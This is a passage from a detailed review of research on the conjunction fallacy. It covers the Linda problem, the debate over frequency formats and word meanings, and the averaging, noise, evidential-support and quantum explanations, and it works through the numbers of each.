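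They tested this by asking 100 Stanford students to imagine 1,000 women who fit Linda's description. One group of 36 estimated how many were high school teachers, how many were bank tellers, and how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". A second group of 33 estimated only the teachers and the bank tellers, and a third group of 31 estimated only the teachers and the feminist bank tellers. In the first group, 64% obeyed the conjunction rule. The usual effect came back when the second and third groups were compared. The median answer was 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers, so the estimate for the smaller set was at least two and a half times as large.

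This is good evidence that a frequency format alone does not remove the effect, since everyone saw the same format. But it comes from a single problem with about 30 people in each group. The wording is also a weakness, because "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean the bank tellers together with the active feminists, a larger set than the bank tellers alone. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman returned to the question in joint experiments in 2001.

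Gigerenzer called the result interesting and didn't dispute it, but he objected that it showed no inconsistency, because no student had judged both statements. He made a similar objection to the experiment on words ending in "-ing". Kahneman and Tversky now said that the same students had made both estimates at different points in a questionnaire, but an earlier paper by Tversky and Derek Koehler had described separate groups. If the groups were separate, no student had contradicted themselves there either.

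Kahneman and Tversky compared this objection to rejecting a drug trial because no patient had taken both drugs. In their postscript they added that the pattern needs an explanation whether or not anyone calls it an error, and that Gigerenzer had offered none. Collins agrees with Gigerenzer that the pattern doesn't violate internal consistency, but sides with Kahneman and Tversky on this point.

### Vague heuristics and narrow norms

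Gigerenzer's broader complaint was that "representativeness" is a label that can explain almost any result after the fact. Psychologists say people judged by representativeness when they give too little weight to how common something is, and can say they anchored on it when they give it too much. He also criticized the claim that counts help because they make the correct answer "transparent", comparing it to the explanation by Molière's doctor that opium makes people sleepy because of its "dormative properties".

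Kahneman and Tversky answered that researchers can measure representativeness separately, as they had done with Linda. They also pointed out that the Gestalt rules of visual perception, such as the rule that people group similar shapes together, have proved useful even though they don't predict how people will see every picture.

The charge of vagueness is stronger against Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of why some wordings reduce the error than against their claims about resemblance. Measured resemblance does predict which statements people will overrate, and the experiment with 1,000 women tested a prediction that could have failed. But Kahneman and Tversky had no independent way to measure how visible the overlap between two statements is, so they couldn't predict how far a new wording would reduce the error. Gigerenzer's own models didn't fill this gap, because the ones he cited dealt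 with overconfidence and the medical type of problem.

His charge that the norm is too narrow went beyond single events. He also argued that Kahneman and Tversky had applied the conjunction rule without asking what "probable" and "and" mean to someone who has just read about Linda. This suggests that counts might also help because "frequency" is a less ambiguous word than "probability". Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) tested this idea in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*.

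## The view that subjects take the words in a sensible but different sense

People who understand a question differently from the experimenter can seem to break the conjunction rule even though their beliefs obey it. Critics of the Linda problem have proposed three such readings. People might take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist", or "probable" to mean "plausible" or "credible". They might also read "and" as combining two groups, so that "bank tellers and feminists" covers all the bank tellers and all the feminists.

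### What each reading would excuse

If "bank teller" means "bank teller who isn't a feminist", the two statements about Linda describe separate groups of women, and people can rank them in either order. For example, someone might give a 2% chance that Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist, and a 6% chance that she is both. The chance that she is a bank teller of any kind is then 8%, so the 6% doesn't break the rule. This reading could excuse everyone who chose the conjunction when the two statements stood side by side. It is less plausible when people see "bank teller" without the conjunction, because nothing next to it suggests the contrast.

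If people take "probable" to mean "plausible", more of their answers would be excusable. A story can become more plausible as it gains detail, so people could prefer the conjunction whether or not they also saw "bank teller" alone. Dictionaries give this reading some support. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found one that lists "credible", as in "a credible story", among the meanings of "likely". Their participants spoke German, whose word for "probable", *wahrscheinlich*, derives from a Latin compound of "true" and "similar". The English "likely" once meant "similar" too. If people understand the question in that sense, they are right to judge resemblance, and Tversky and Kahneman would have described their behavior correctly but been wrong to call it an error. But this reading can't excuse people whose question doesn't contain "probable" or a similar word, such as those who estimate how many women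 are bank tellers.

The union reading applies to the fewest cases. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, illustrate it with the sentence "We have invited friends and colleagues to the party", which doesn't mean that only colleagues who are also friends are coming. On this reading, the high estimates for "bank tellers and active feminists" in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with 1,000 women might not be errors. But Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity doesn't arise in the original problem, where Linda "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

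The usual ranking doesn't fit the union reading either. If the combination covered everyone in either group, it would be at least as probable as "active in the feminist movement", but most people rank it lower. In one study that Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite, participants ranked eight statements from most to least probable, and the average ranks were 2.0 for the feminist statement, 4.6 for the combination and 5.9 for "bank teller".

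### Why Linda's description seems to matter

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners work out what speakers mean by assuming that speakers are trying to cooperate. He called the standards that listeners expect speakers to meet maxims. The maxim of relevance is that a contribution should bear on the matter at hand, and the maxim of quantity is that it should be as informative as the conversation requires. For example, if a waiter offers "coffee or coffee with milk", customers will take the first option to be black coffee. Coffee with milk is still coffee, but a waiter who meant coffee of any kind would have had no reason to list both.

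The maxim of quantity can lead people to hear "bank teller" in the same way. Politzer and Noveck (1991), in *Are conjunction rule violations the result of conversational rule violations?*, argued that comparing a class with its own subclass is so unusual that people read "Linda is a bank teller" as "Linda is a bank teller and is not active in the feminist movement". *The role of pragmatic rules in the conjunction fallacy* (2001) similarly argues that asking whether a class includes its subclass is uninformative, so people assume the experimenter must be asking something else. In an experiment it reports, participants found a logically correct answer unacceptable when it implied a breach of conversational rules.

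To test their idea, Politzer and Noveck wrote a problem in which the shorter statement was much harder to misread. It included the statements that Roland took an exam, that he failed it and that he passed it. Nobody is likely to read "took an exam" as "took an exam and didn't fail it" when "passed" is also on the list. The violation rate was 29%, compared with 77% for the Linda problem. Politzer and Noveck predicted this, but Tversky and Kahneman would have too, because a person obviously has to take an exam in order to fail it.

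The maxim of relevance can affect how people hear "probable". If the question is about mathematical probability, people don't need the description of Linda to see that the conjunction isn't more probable. The philosopher Jonathan Adler, whom Hertwig and Gigerenzer quote, wrote that on a purely formal reading the description would be an "uncooperative, because irrelevant, contribution". People who assume that the experimenter is cooperating will therefore look for a question that the description helps to answer, such as which statement makes the more credible story about her.

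One objection is that the sketch is useful even on the mathematical reading, because it helps people decide whether Linda is more likely to be a feminist or a bank teller. Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that relevance is a matter of degree, and that the mathematical reading makes the sketch less relevant than it could be. But if people made the error to avoid treating the sketch as irrelevant, they should make the error less often when the sketch has other uses. People given Tversky and Kahneman's list of eight statements needed the sketch to rank the five fillers, but they made the error about as often as students who saw only the two statements being compared.

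There is also evidence from problems with no sketch at all. Stolarz-Fantino, Fantino and colleagues (2003), in *The Conjunction Effect*, describe an earlier experiment in which some students read only, "Ralph is 34 years old. You know nothing else about him." Of these students, 41% still rated it more likely that Ralph was a building inspector who played in a heavy-metal band than that one of the two parts was true. With a description of Ralph as dull and somewhat compulsive, the figure was 78%. People can't be trying to make a description relevant when they don't have one, so the maxim of relevance can't explain the 41%. It could explain some of the increase to 78%, but so could resemblance. (When Tversky and Kahneman removed Linda's description, nearly everyone obeyed the rule, so the 41% may not apply to other problems.)

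### Asking people what they meant by "bank teller"

In *Conversational Implicature, Conscious Representation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, Dulany and Hilton (1991) argued that a response counts as a fallacy only if the person took the shorter statement to include every case it logically covers. In their first experiment, people who had finished the Linda problem chose what they had taken the "bank teller" statement to mean. The options were that Linda was not active in the feminist movement, that she probably was, that she probably wasn't, or that she was a bank teller whether or not she was active.

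Hertwig and Gigerenzer report that 32 of the 61 participants ranked the conjunction higher. Sixteen of these 32 had taken "bank teller" in the "whether or not" sense, so Dulany and Hilton would say that 26% of the 61 committed a fallacy. Across their four experiments, Dulany and Hilton put the figure between 0% and 38%.

The 26% figure understates how common the error was among people who understood the statement as intended. Even if all 29 participants who obeyed the rule took "bank teller" in the inclusive sense, 16 of the 45 people who took it that way, or 36%, broke the rule. If some of the 29 understood it differently, the share was higher.

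The other readings also may not all excuse the answer. Someone who takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean "Linda is a bank teller and is probably a feminist" has no obvious reason to think it more probable that she is a bank teller and definitely a feminist. People reported their understanding after answering, so some may have picked the meaning that made their answer look sensible.

In the second experiment, the most common interpretation that would excuse subjects' answers was that the evidence was insufficient for saying more. On this view, people take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean "Linda is a bank teller, and I can't tell whether she is a feminist". Those who have just read about her interest in discrimination and her protests may reject this because they feel they can tell. That would be a reasonable response to someone who said this in conversation. But they are rejecting a claim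 about how much the speaker knows, and rejecting it doesn't make Linda any less likely to be a bank teller.

Dulany and Hilton found that subjects' reports of a statement's representativeness were strongly related both to preferring the conjunction and to reading the shorter statement in a narrower sense. They concluded that resemblance and conversational assumptions together shape how people understand a statement before they judge it. If they are right, showing that an answer follows resemblance doesn't prove that it is an error.

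### What people take "probable" to mean

Hertwig and Gigerenzer began by asking people what they thought "probability" meant. In Study 1, 18 students at the University of Munich ranked the statements about Linda, and 15 of them (83%) violated the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the problem to an imaginary participant whose German wasn't good enough to understand the word for "probability". Only seven of their 39 paraphrases of the word were mathematical, such as "frequency" or "percentage". Twelve of the 15 who had violated the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase, while two of the three who had obeyed it gave at least one.

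The same students then chose from a list of 13 possible meanings, and 56 of their 64 choices were nonmathematical. The list contained more nonmathematical meanings than mathematical ones, but students still chose each nonmathematical meaning about twice as often on average (5.6 times against 2.7).

This shows that people don't naturally explain "probability" in mathematical terms, at least in this setting. It's weaker evidence that their answers were correct given what they took the word to mean. The most common paraphrase was "possibility", and "conceivability" was also among the top four. But it's possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller only if it's possible for her to be a bank teller, and anyone who conceives of the first also conceives of the second. So people who judged how possible or conceivable the statements were should still not have ranked the conjunction higher. Reading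 the word as "plausibility", which eight students chose from the list, would better justify that ranking.

The students gave their paraphrases after ranking the statements, so some may have been describing how they reached their answers rather than how they understood the question. Six of the 17 who answered a further question said they had taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", and all six had also given at least one nonmathematical paraphrase. The same person can therefore adopt more than one reading, so researchers can't add up the shares of people whose answers each reading might excuse without counting some people more than once.

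In Study 2, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tried to change how participants interpreted "probable" while keeping the question the same. They first asked some participants how good an example Linda was of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller, and then asked the usual question about probability. These participants had already used the description of Linda to answer the first question, so they no longer needed an unusual sense of "probable" to make the description relevant. The maxim of quantity should also have discouraged them from repeating their judgments of typicality, since an experimenter who has just asked about typicality presumably wants to know something else.

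The participants were 90 students at the University of Salzburg, in four groups:

| | Probability question only | Typicality question first |
|---|---|---|
| Answered silently | 88% violated the rule (21 of 24) | 59% (13 of 22) |
| Thought aloud | 82% (18 of 22) | 27% (6 of 22) |

The typicality question had an effect in both rows, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why the effect was so much larger when people thought aloud. Thinking aloud had almost no effect by itself. With groups this small, a few people can change a percentage considerably. If the rate among those who answered silently had stayed at 88%, about 19 of the 22 would have violated the rule instead of 13.

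The recordings show that some people gave answers that fit the conjunction rule without reasoning from it. Sixteen people in the group with the 27% rate ranked the conjunction last. Five of them mentioned that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. Seven said that nobody could be both a bank teller and a feminist, which is a poor reason for a ranking that fits the rule.

The result is also consistent with Tversky and Kahneman's theory. They had suggested that some people judge by resemblance because they fail to notice that it differs from what the question asks for. A separate question about typicality could make that difference obvious. It would then lower the violation rate by correcting a mistake, whereas on Hertwig and Gigerenzer's account it would do so by changing which question people think they are answering.

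### Whether the word or the group makes the difference

Hertwig and Gigerenzer also used their theory to explain why frequency formats reduce the error. "How many?" has few meanings other than the mathematical one, so people don't have to guess what the experimenter wants. Tversky and Kahneman had instead credited "extensional cues", such as the mention of 100 men, which help people see the overlap.

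In Study 3, Hertwig and Gigerenzer told 20 Munich students that 200 women in an opinion poll fitted Linda's description, and asked how many were bank tellers, active feminists, or both. Nobody violated the conjunction rule. When the students paraphrased "frequency", 54 of their 55 responses were mathematical. But the two most common paraphrases were "how often" and "number", and the students may have taken these from the words "how many" in the question.

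Study 3 couldn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it had introduced a group of women and removed the word "probability" at the same time. Study 4 tested these changes separately. If the group helps, removing the details about it should bring the error back, and adding a group to a probability question should reduce the error. If the word matters more, neither change should make much difference. The 98 participants, again students in Salzburg, each received one of four versions (one person didn't finish).

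| What participants read | What they estimated | Share violating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 200 women with Linda's features | How many of the 200 | 13% (3 of 23) |
| A description of Linda, then "imagine 200 women" who fit it | How many of the 200 | 20% (5 of 25) |
| A description of Linda, then "imagine women" who fit it | How many of these women | 16% (4 of 25) |
| 200 women with Linda's features, from whom Linda was picked by chance | The probability for Linda | 67% (16 of 24) |

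These results favor Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation. The error didn't return when they left out the size of the group, the cue Tversky and Kahneman had emphasized, and it remained common when they mentioned the group but asked for a probability.

The separation wasn't complete, though. People who read the third version still had to imagine a set of women and fill in both its size and the number of bank tellers. That could encourage them to think about individual cases at least as much as the number 200 would. In the fourth version, the final question was about one woman again, so people could easily forget the other 199. A defender of extensional cues could therefore say that the third version still had such a cue and that people ignored the one in the fourth.

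The health survey is a more serious problem for Hertwig and Gigerenzer. They classify "percentage" as a mathematical term, yet Tversky and Kahneman's students violated the rule much more often with percentages than with counts. If both wordings make it clear that the question is mathematical, the difference must have some other cause. An obvious candidate is that counts make the overlap easier to see. Hertwig and Gigerenzer ran the health survey with the word "probability" (63% of 24 people violated the rule) and with counts (13% of 24), but they didn't try percentages.

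They had correctly predicted that the 63% would be lower than the rate for Linda, because the health survey contains almost no personal description that a mathematical reading would make irrelevant. A tennis problem about Boris Becker gave a similar figure of 58%. But participants always received these two problems after a Linda problem, which might have affected their answers.

In an experiment by Macdonald and Gilhooly, people who ranked the statements about Linda by "believability" gave nearly the same average ranks as people who ranked them by "probability". Hertwig and Gigerenzer took this as a sign that the two words mean much the same to participants. But the rankings should also match if people judge by resemblance whatever the word means, so the result supports the view that subjects take "probability" in a different sense less than it first appears to.

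### Ranking and estimating

Part of the benefit of frequency formats comes from the fact that they usually have people estimate numbers instead of ranking statements. Hertwig and Chase (1998), in *Many reasons or just one*, compared the two tasks in three studies with 460 people. Violations were about 30 percentage points less common when people estimated probabilities than when they ranked them. Their explanation, as Hertwig and Gigerenzer summarize it, is that people combine the probabilities of the parts by some rule when they estimate but not when they rank.

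Across earlier studies of the Linda problem, the median violation rate was 87% when people ranked probabilities and 17% when they estimated frequencies. About 30 points of this 70-point difference probably come from estimating instead of ranking, which leaves roughly 40 for the change of wording or for the group of women. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also use the switch from ranking to estimating to explain the drop from 88% in the ranking version of Study 2 to 67% in the last version of Study 4, where people estimated probabilities.

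Tversky and Kahneman's nine-point rating scale hadn't reduced violations nearly as much, so producing actual numbers may help people in a way that rating each statement doesn't.

Wording the question in frequencies doesn't always reduce violations of the conjunction rule when people have to rank the options. In a study that Hertwig reported in 1995, 21 of 25 people (84%) violated the rule when they ranked groups of women by frequency, compared with 3 of 23 who estimated the frequencies. Hertwig and colleagues later suggested that some of this gap came from the union reading, because the combined group was described as "bank tellers and active feminists". They also suggested that rankings lead people to expect categories that don't overlap, as in a list of the world's richest people, which would encourage the "not a feminist" reading even in a question about frequencies.

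### Bets and numerical estimates

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman considered a conversational explanation slightly different from the three above. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% is more useful than one of 3% to 12%, even though it is more likely to be wrong. They therefore suggested that an uncertain speaker may choose the statement that best combines information and probability. If someone asks what Linda is up to these days, "she's a feminist bank teller" could be a better answer than "she's a bank teller".

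They didn't think this explained the fallacy. They doubted that people would take an instruction to rank statements by probability as one to rank them by how informative they are. They also pointed out that people make the same error in bets and numerical estimates, to which "the conversational analysis simply does not apply".

This reply is stronger against some readings than others. A bet removes the word "probable", so it should help anyone whose only problem was hearing that word as "plausible". Hertwig and Gigerenzer note that violations in the Linda problem fell when people chose a bet, which is consistent with their view. But a small majority still broke the rule. Some of them may have thought the bet on "bank teller" paid out only if Linda wasn't a feminist, since a bet doesn't prevent that reading. The dice bet avoids this difficulty, but Hertwig and Gigerenzer point out that people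 could have misread it as a bet on color counts.

Instructions to think about probability have had mixed success. Donovan and Epstein told people to treat the Linda problem as essentially statistical. Hertwig and Gigerenzer calculate that violations were about 30 percentage points below the usual level, but more than half of the participants still made the error. In another experiment, described by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, students were told to judge by probability, not by the "intuitive appeal" of the description, and 86% still showed the effect. Neither instruction defined "probability", so someone who thought it meant plausibility could have followed either one and given the same answer.

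Questions about word counts are harder to reinterpret. Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, asking people to estimate how many seven-letter words of a given kind appear in a 2,000-word passage. When separate groups of 31 people each made one estimate, the median was 300 for words ending in "-ing" and 50 for words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. When another 31 people made both estimates, the medians were 150 and 250, and only 26% gave the higher estimate for "-ing" words.

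Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute this improvement to people seeing both options. They warn against inferring inconsistency from the answers of separate groups, because each question brings its own context to mind. Still, the questions given to the separate groups contained no personality sketch that people might try to make relevant and no "probable" or "and" that they might reinterpret, so none of the three readings can explain why the estimate for the smaller set was six times as large.

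## Other explanations: averaging, evidential support, noise and trust in the source

Some psychologists accept that people who prefer "feminist bank teller" have made a mistake but doubt that resemblance causes it, partly because people make the same mistake when they have nothing to compare the conjunction with. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) describes two such experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen. One asked about the eyes and hair color of aliens on imaginary planets, about which nobody could have a stereotype. People broke the conjunction rule as often as they did with Linda-type problems whose parts were equally probable. In the other experiment, each part of the conjunction described a different person, as in "Linda is an active feminist and Bill plays jazz," and the error was as common as usual.

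The second result is weaker evidence against resemblance than the first. A defender of resemblance could say that the feminist half of the statement still suits Linda and makes all of it sound right. The second result also fits poorly with the heart attack problem, where splitting the two facts between Mr. F. and Mr. G. halved the violation rate. The result with the aliens is harder to reconcile with resemblance, but Tversky and Kahneman never claimed that resemblance causes every violation. They thought some errors might come from averaging, particularly when people receive the probabilities of the parts as numbers.

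### Averaging the parts

Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, made averaging the main explanation. On their account, people judge each part and then take a weighted average. If A is the less probable part, then

estimate for (A and B) = w × P(A) + (1 − w) × P(B),

where w is between 0.5 and 1, so the less probable part counts for more. Suppose someone gives "bank teller" 10% and "feminist" 80%, and w is 0.8. Their estimate for the conjunction is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24%. An average of two different numbers always lies between them, so it is always higher than the lower one.

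Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) trace this habit to a general tendency to combine information by adding, which they connect to people having limited capacity and handling information one piece at a time. Sundh and Denrell, in *Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, point out that when people know the probabilities of the parts only roughly, a weighted average can correlate better with the true probability of the conjunction than a product does. Averaging would then help someone judge which of several conjunctions is most likely, but it wouldn't help them compare a conjunction with its own parts, because estimates can correlate well with the truth while all being too high.

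Simple averaging predicts too many errors, because it implies that everyone will break the rule every time unless the two parts are equally probable. Nilsson and colleagues therefore added random variation, which sometimes pushes the estimate for the conjunction below that for the lower part. But this variation pushes estimates up as often as down, so the model still predicts that at least half of people will break the rule for any pair of statements. Costello and Watts report that Fisk and Pidgeon found violation rates of up to 85% when one part was unlikely and the other likely, but as low as 10% when both were unlikely.

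The problem about Peter, the mile runner, tests averaging in another way. Seventy-six percent of the students ranked the combination of a fast second half-mile and a mile under four minutes above at least one of its parts, and this includes the 48% who ranked it above both. No average can be higher than both of the numbers that go into it. (The students weren't just careless. None of them ranked a mile under four minutes above a mile under 4:06.)

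Random variation could push an average above both parts, but it doesn't explain these figures well. The average lies at least as close to the lower part as to the higher one, so variation should push it below both parts at least as often as above both. But only 24% of students ranked the conjunction below both parts, half as many as ranked it above both. *Double Conjunction Fallacies in Physicians' Probability Judgment* (Crupi, Elia and colleagues, 2018) found that physicians also rank conjunctions above both parts when asked about diagnosis and prognosis.

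Tversky and Kahneman objected more generally that people pay attention to how the parts go together. They observed that people think a student is more likely to be in the upper half of the class in both mathematics and physics, or in the lower half in both, than in the upper half in one and the lower half in the other. Each part alone has a probability of about 50%, so any formula that uses only the probabilities of the parts must give all these combinations the same value. People's judgments here are sensible, since students who are good at one subject tend to be good at the other. Averaging may well describe what people do with unrelated facts about aliens, but it leaves out the connection that makes a story about a runner or a heart attack convincing.

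### Coherent beliefs with random errors

In Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, the starting point is almost the opposite. People reason according to probability theory, but random errors affect the estimates that they give. Suppose that someone estimates the probability of A by counting the share of episodes in memory that contain it. Each time they check an episode, there is a chance d that they misread it, either by missing an A or by seeing one that isn't there. They correctly count A in a share (1 − d) × P(A) of episodes, and wrongly count it in a share d × (1 − P(A)). The average estimate is therefore

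(1 − d) × P(A) + d × (1 − P(A)) = d + (1 − 2d) × P(A).

If d is 10%, an event with a probability of 5% gets an average estimate of 14%, and one with a probability of 95% gets 86%. The errors don't cancel out, even though each kind of misreading is equally likely. When an event is rare, there are many more chances to count it when it didn't happen than to miss it when it did, so estimates are too high on average. This matches the common finding that people avoid extreme probabilities.

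It also explains why people's estimates for separate possibilities tend to add up to more than their estimate that any one of them will happen. If n events are mutually exclusive, the sum of their average estimates exceeds the average estimate for "one of these happens" by (n − 1) × d. With four events and d at 10%, the excess is 30 percentage points.

The same formula applies to conjunctions. If the true figures in someone's memory are 5% for "bank teller" and 4% for "feminist bank teller", and d is 10%, the average estimates are 14% and 13.2%. The conjunction has the lower average for any d below one half, because the gap between the averages is (1 − 2d) times the gap between the true figures. But single estimates scatter around their averages. If each comes from 100 remembered episodes, its standard deviation is three percentage points, and with the scatter treated as a bell curve, the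 conjunction gets the higher estimate about 43% of the time. If the true figures were 30% and 10%, that would almost never happen. The theory therefore predicts the most errors when one part is unlikely and the other is likely, especially when the second is likely given the first, and experiments usually find this.

However, equal noise in the two estimates can't produce a violation rate above 50%. The average estimate for the conjunction is never higher than the average for the part, so random scatter can at most give the conjunction an even chance of coming out higher. That is far below the 85% who choose "feminist bank teller". The limit is lower in the mile-runner problem. If three equally noisy estimates are independent and the conjunction doesn't have the highest average, it should come out above both of its parts at most a third of the time, but 48% of students put it above both.

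Costello and Watts acknowledged in 2016 that high violation rates were a challenge for their original theory, and extended it to deal with them. The theory can get past the limit if people misread conjunctions more often than single events, which is plausible because they have to recall two things at once. If the error rate is 20% for conjunctions and 10% for single events, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" becomes 0.2 + 0.6 × 4% = 22.4%, compared with 14% for "bank teller", and most people would break the rule.

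Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater reached similar formulas in 2020 without assuming that people misread anything. In their theory, people call a few cases to mind and, because a few cases are weak evidence, move their estimate towards 50%. Someone who finds k examples among N cases estimates (k + b) / (N + 2b), where b measures how cautious they are. On average this equals the formula above, with d replaced by b / (N + 2b). If people consider fewer cases for a conjunction, they move that estimate further towards 50%. If b = 1 and people consider ten cases for "bank teller" and five for "feminist bank teller", their average estimates are 12.5% and 17.1%, and the conjunction gets the higher estimate about two thirds of the time.

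The strongest evidence for noise is a test in which the errors should cancel. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

If every estimate has the same error rate, d, the formula adds d twice and subtracts it twice, so people's average answers should also give zero. Costello and Watts found that the result was very close to zero in data from two experiments, even though the individual estimates were biased. They argued that people using rules of thumb would have no reason to make errors that cancel out so closely.

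But averaging predicts the same result, as Costello and Watts accept in their later paper. In the example above, someone who averages gives 24% to "bank teller and feminist". If they put the heavier weight on the more probable part for "or", they give 66% to "bank teller or feminist". These add up to 90%, the same as 10% plus 80%. So the test is evidence against some theories of how people go wrong, but not against averaging. The obvious repair for the 50% limit, a higher error rate for compound statements, would also weaken the prediction that made the noise theory attractive, because the errors would no longer cancel. With error rates of 10% for single events and 20% for compound ones, two events that each have a probability of 10% would give −16 percentage points instead of zero.

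Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, add that even if noise fully explained the error, people's judgments would still be systematically biased. A person can follow a sound procedure and still reach a wrong answer that they would give again. Crupi and Tentori also argue that noise doesn't explain the error, citing experiments on how evidence bears on each part of a conjunction.

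### How far the evidence supports a statement

Evidence can support a statement without making it probable. In the medical problem about a rare disease, a positive test raises the chance of illness from 0.1% to about 2%, so it strongly supports a diagnosis that is still unlikely. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, proposed that people's answers to conjunction problems follow this kind of support. People may correctly assess how the sketch bears on the statements about Linda, but mistakenly use that assessment to answer a question about probability.

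Evidence can support the less probable of two statements. For example, before reading the sketch, someone might give a 2% chance that Linda is a bank teller and a 0.2% chance that she is a feminist bank teller. After reading it, they lower the first figure to 1% and raise the second to 0.8%. "Bank teller" is still more probable, as it has to be, but the sketch counts against it and in favor of "feminist bank teller". The figures are consistent because the chance that she is a bank teller but not a feminist falls from 1.8% to 0.2%.

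A common measure of support is the logarithm of

P(evidence given the statement) / P(evidence given that the statement is false).

The logarithm is positive if the evidence supports the statement and negative if it counts against it. In the example, the ratio is about 0.5 for "bank teller" and about 4 for "feminist bank teller". Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori proved that their account doesn't depend on which of several rival measures they use.

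The evidential support account is close to the resemblance theory. The chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* points out that Tenenbaum and Griffiths had already proposed the same logarithm as a definition of representativeness, and presents support as a more precise and general version of that idea. Support also covers problems without a sketch. For example, having had a heart attack is evidence that Mr. F. is over 55, so one part of the conjunction supports the other.

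Support and probability usually rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them causes the error. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013), in *On the determinants of the conjunction fallacy*, designed four experiments to separate them. In one, participants learned that O. has a degree in violin performance, and chose the most probable of three statements:

- O. is an expert mountaineer.
- O. is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons.
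- O. is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella.

Most participants thought the umbrella more probable than the music lessons, since nearly everyone owns an umbrella, but they thought the degree supported the music lessons more. If people average, the umbrella should cause more errors, because adding a more probable part raises the average more. The original noise theory makes the same prediction, since a part that is nearly certain hardly lowers the true probability of the conjunction. Yet 83% of those who made the error chose the conjunction with the music lessons. Another problem, which gave no background evidence, offered "M. is Swiss", "M. is Swiss and can ski" and "M. is Swiss and has a driving license". In that problem, 79% of the errors involved skiing, though participants judged the license more probable.

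These results are hard to explain by averaging or by noise, but they don't establish that evidential support is the cause. Chung, Dorst and Mandelkern (2023), in *The conjunction fallacy*, noticed that the music lessons were also more relevant in the conversation. Someone who has just heard about a violin degree may wonder whether O. teaches, but has no reason to wonder about umbrellas. In two experiments based on the same design, they made the added part relevant without making it more probable or better supported, and the error became more common. So relevance could explain at least some of the difference between music lessons and umbrellas.

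Schupbach's *Is the Conjunction Fallacy tied to Probabilistic Confirmation?* (2008) challenged the earlier version of the account, which set out three conditions for the error. He reported that people tended to make the error in some cases that didn't meet the conditions, and tended not to make it in some that met all three. Defenders of the account disputed his reading of these results. A looser claim, that support makes the error more likely, could still be true despite such exceptions, but it is harder to test.

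Fisk, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation*, tried to predict the error from people's own ratings of support. Eighty students and staff at an English university estimated probabilities in five problems, then rated how strongly one fact supported another. Between 33% and 44% made the error in each problem. In the three problems with a sketch (Linda, Bill and the violinist), those who saw more support for the added part were not significantly more likely to make the error. People did make the error more often when they thought the sketch counted against the unlikely part, as the theory predicts. In the two problems without a sketch, support predicted the error only once the statistical model allowed for differences between individuals, and it didn't predict how high people's estimates for the conjunction were.

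This is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds. In every problem, Fisk and colleagues added a detail that the evidence clearly supported, and the average ratings of support were nearly the same for the three problems with sketches. Their analysis therefore depended mostly on differences between people, some of whom may just give higher ratings than others. Tentori, Crupi and Russo had varied the support itself, by showing the same people both music lessons and an umbrella as added details. The two studies are compatible if support affects which details mislead people but a person's rating of that support poorly predicts whether that person will be misled.

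There is separate evidence that people are better at judging support than probability. The chapter describes a study in which 200 students at University College London answered dozens of questions about themselves, such as whether they could ski or liked cigars. The researchers calculated from the answers how probable each trait was for a male or female student, and how much knowing the student's sex raised or lowered that probability, which is the support it gives. Other students from the same university then judged probability and support for 56 combinations of sex and trait, and did so again 7 to 10 days later. Their judgments of support were more accurate and more consistent over time than their judgments of probability. The support judgments also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgments, as one would expect if people partly rely on support when asked about probability.

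### Quantum models

A few researchers use the mathematics of quantum physics to model judgment, without claiming that the brain works like a quantum computer. They represent a person's beliefs about Linda as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's shadow in that direction. If Linda's arrow is at right angles to "bank teller", the probability of "bank teller" is zero. But if "feminist" lies halfway between the two, at 45 degrees to each, thinking about "feminist" first and "bank teller" second gives a probability of ½ × ½, or 25%. The model can therefore produce the error, which in the model depends on the order in which people consider the parts. Tentori and Crupi (2013), in *Why quantum probability does not explain the conjunction fallacy*, argued that existing findings either contradict this approach or give it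 limited support. Busemeyer, Wang and colleagues defended it in a comment on the experiments with violinists and umbrellas. When Costello, Watts and Fisher (2018) tested contrasting predictions of the quantum and noise models in four experiments, the results favored the noise model.

### Trust in the source

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann suggested in 2003 that some of these answers may not be errors. People usually hear statements from someone, and they decide how far to trust that speaker partly by what the speaker says. A detailed report that fits what the listener already knows can be a sign that the speaker is well informed.

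As a simplified example, suppose there are 1,000 women like Linda, of whom 100 are bank tellers, 80 of them feminists. A different informant tells you about each woman. Half of the informants know the truth. The other half guess, saying "bank teller" 20% of the time and "feminist" 20% of the time. The two guesses are independent of each other and of the facts.

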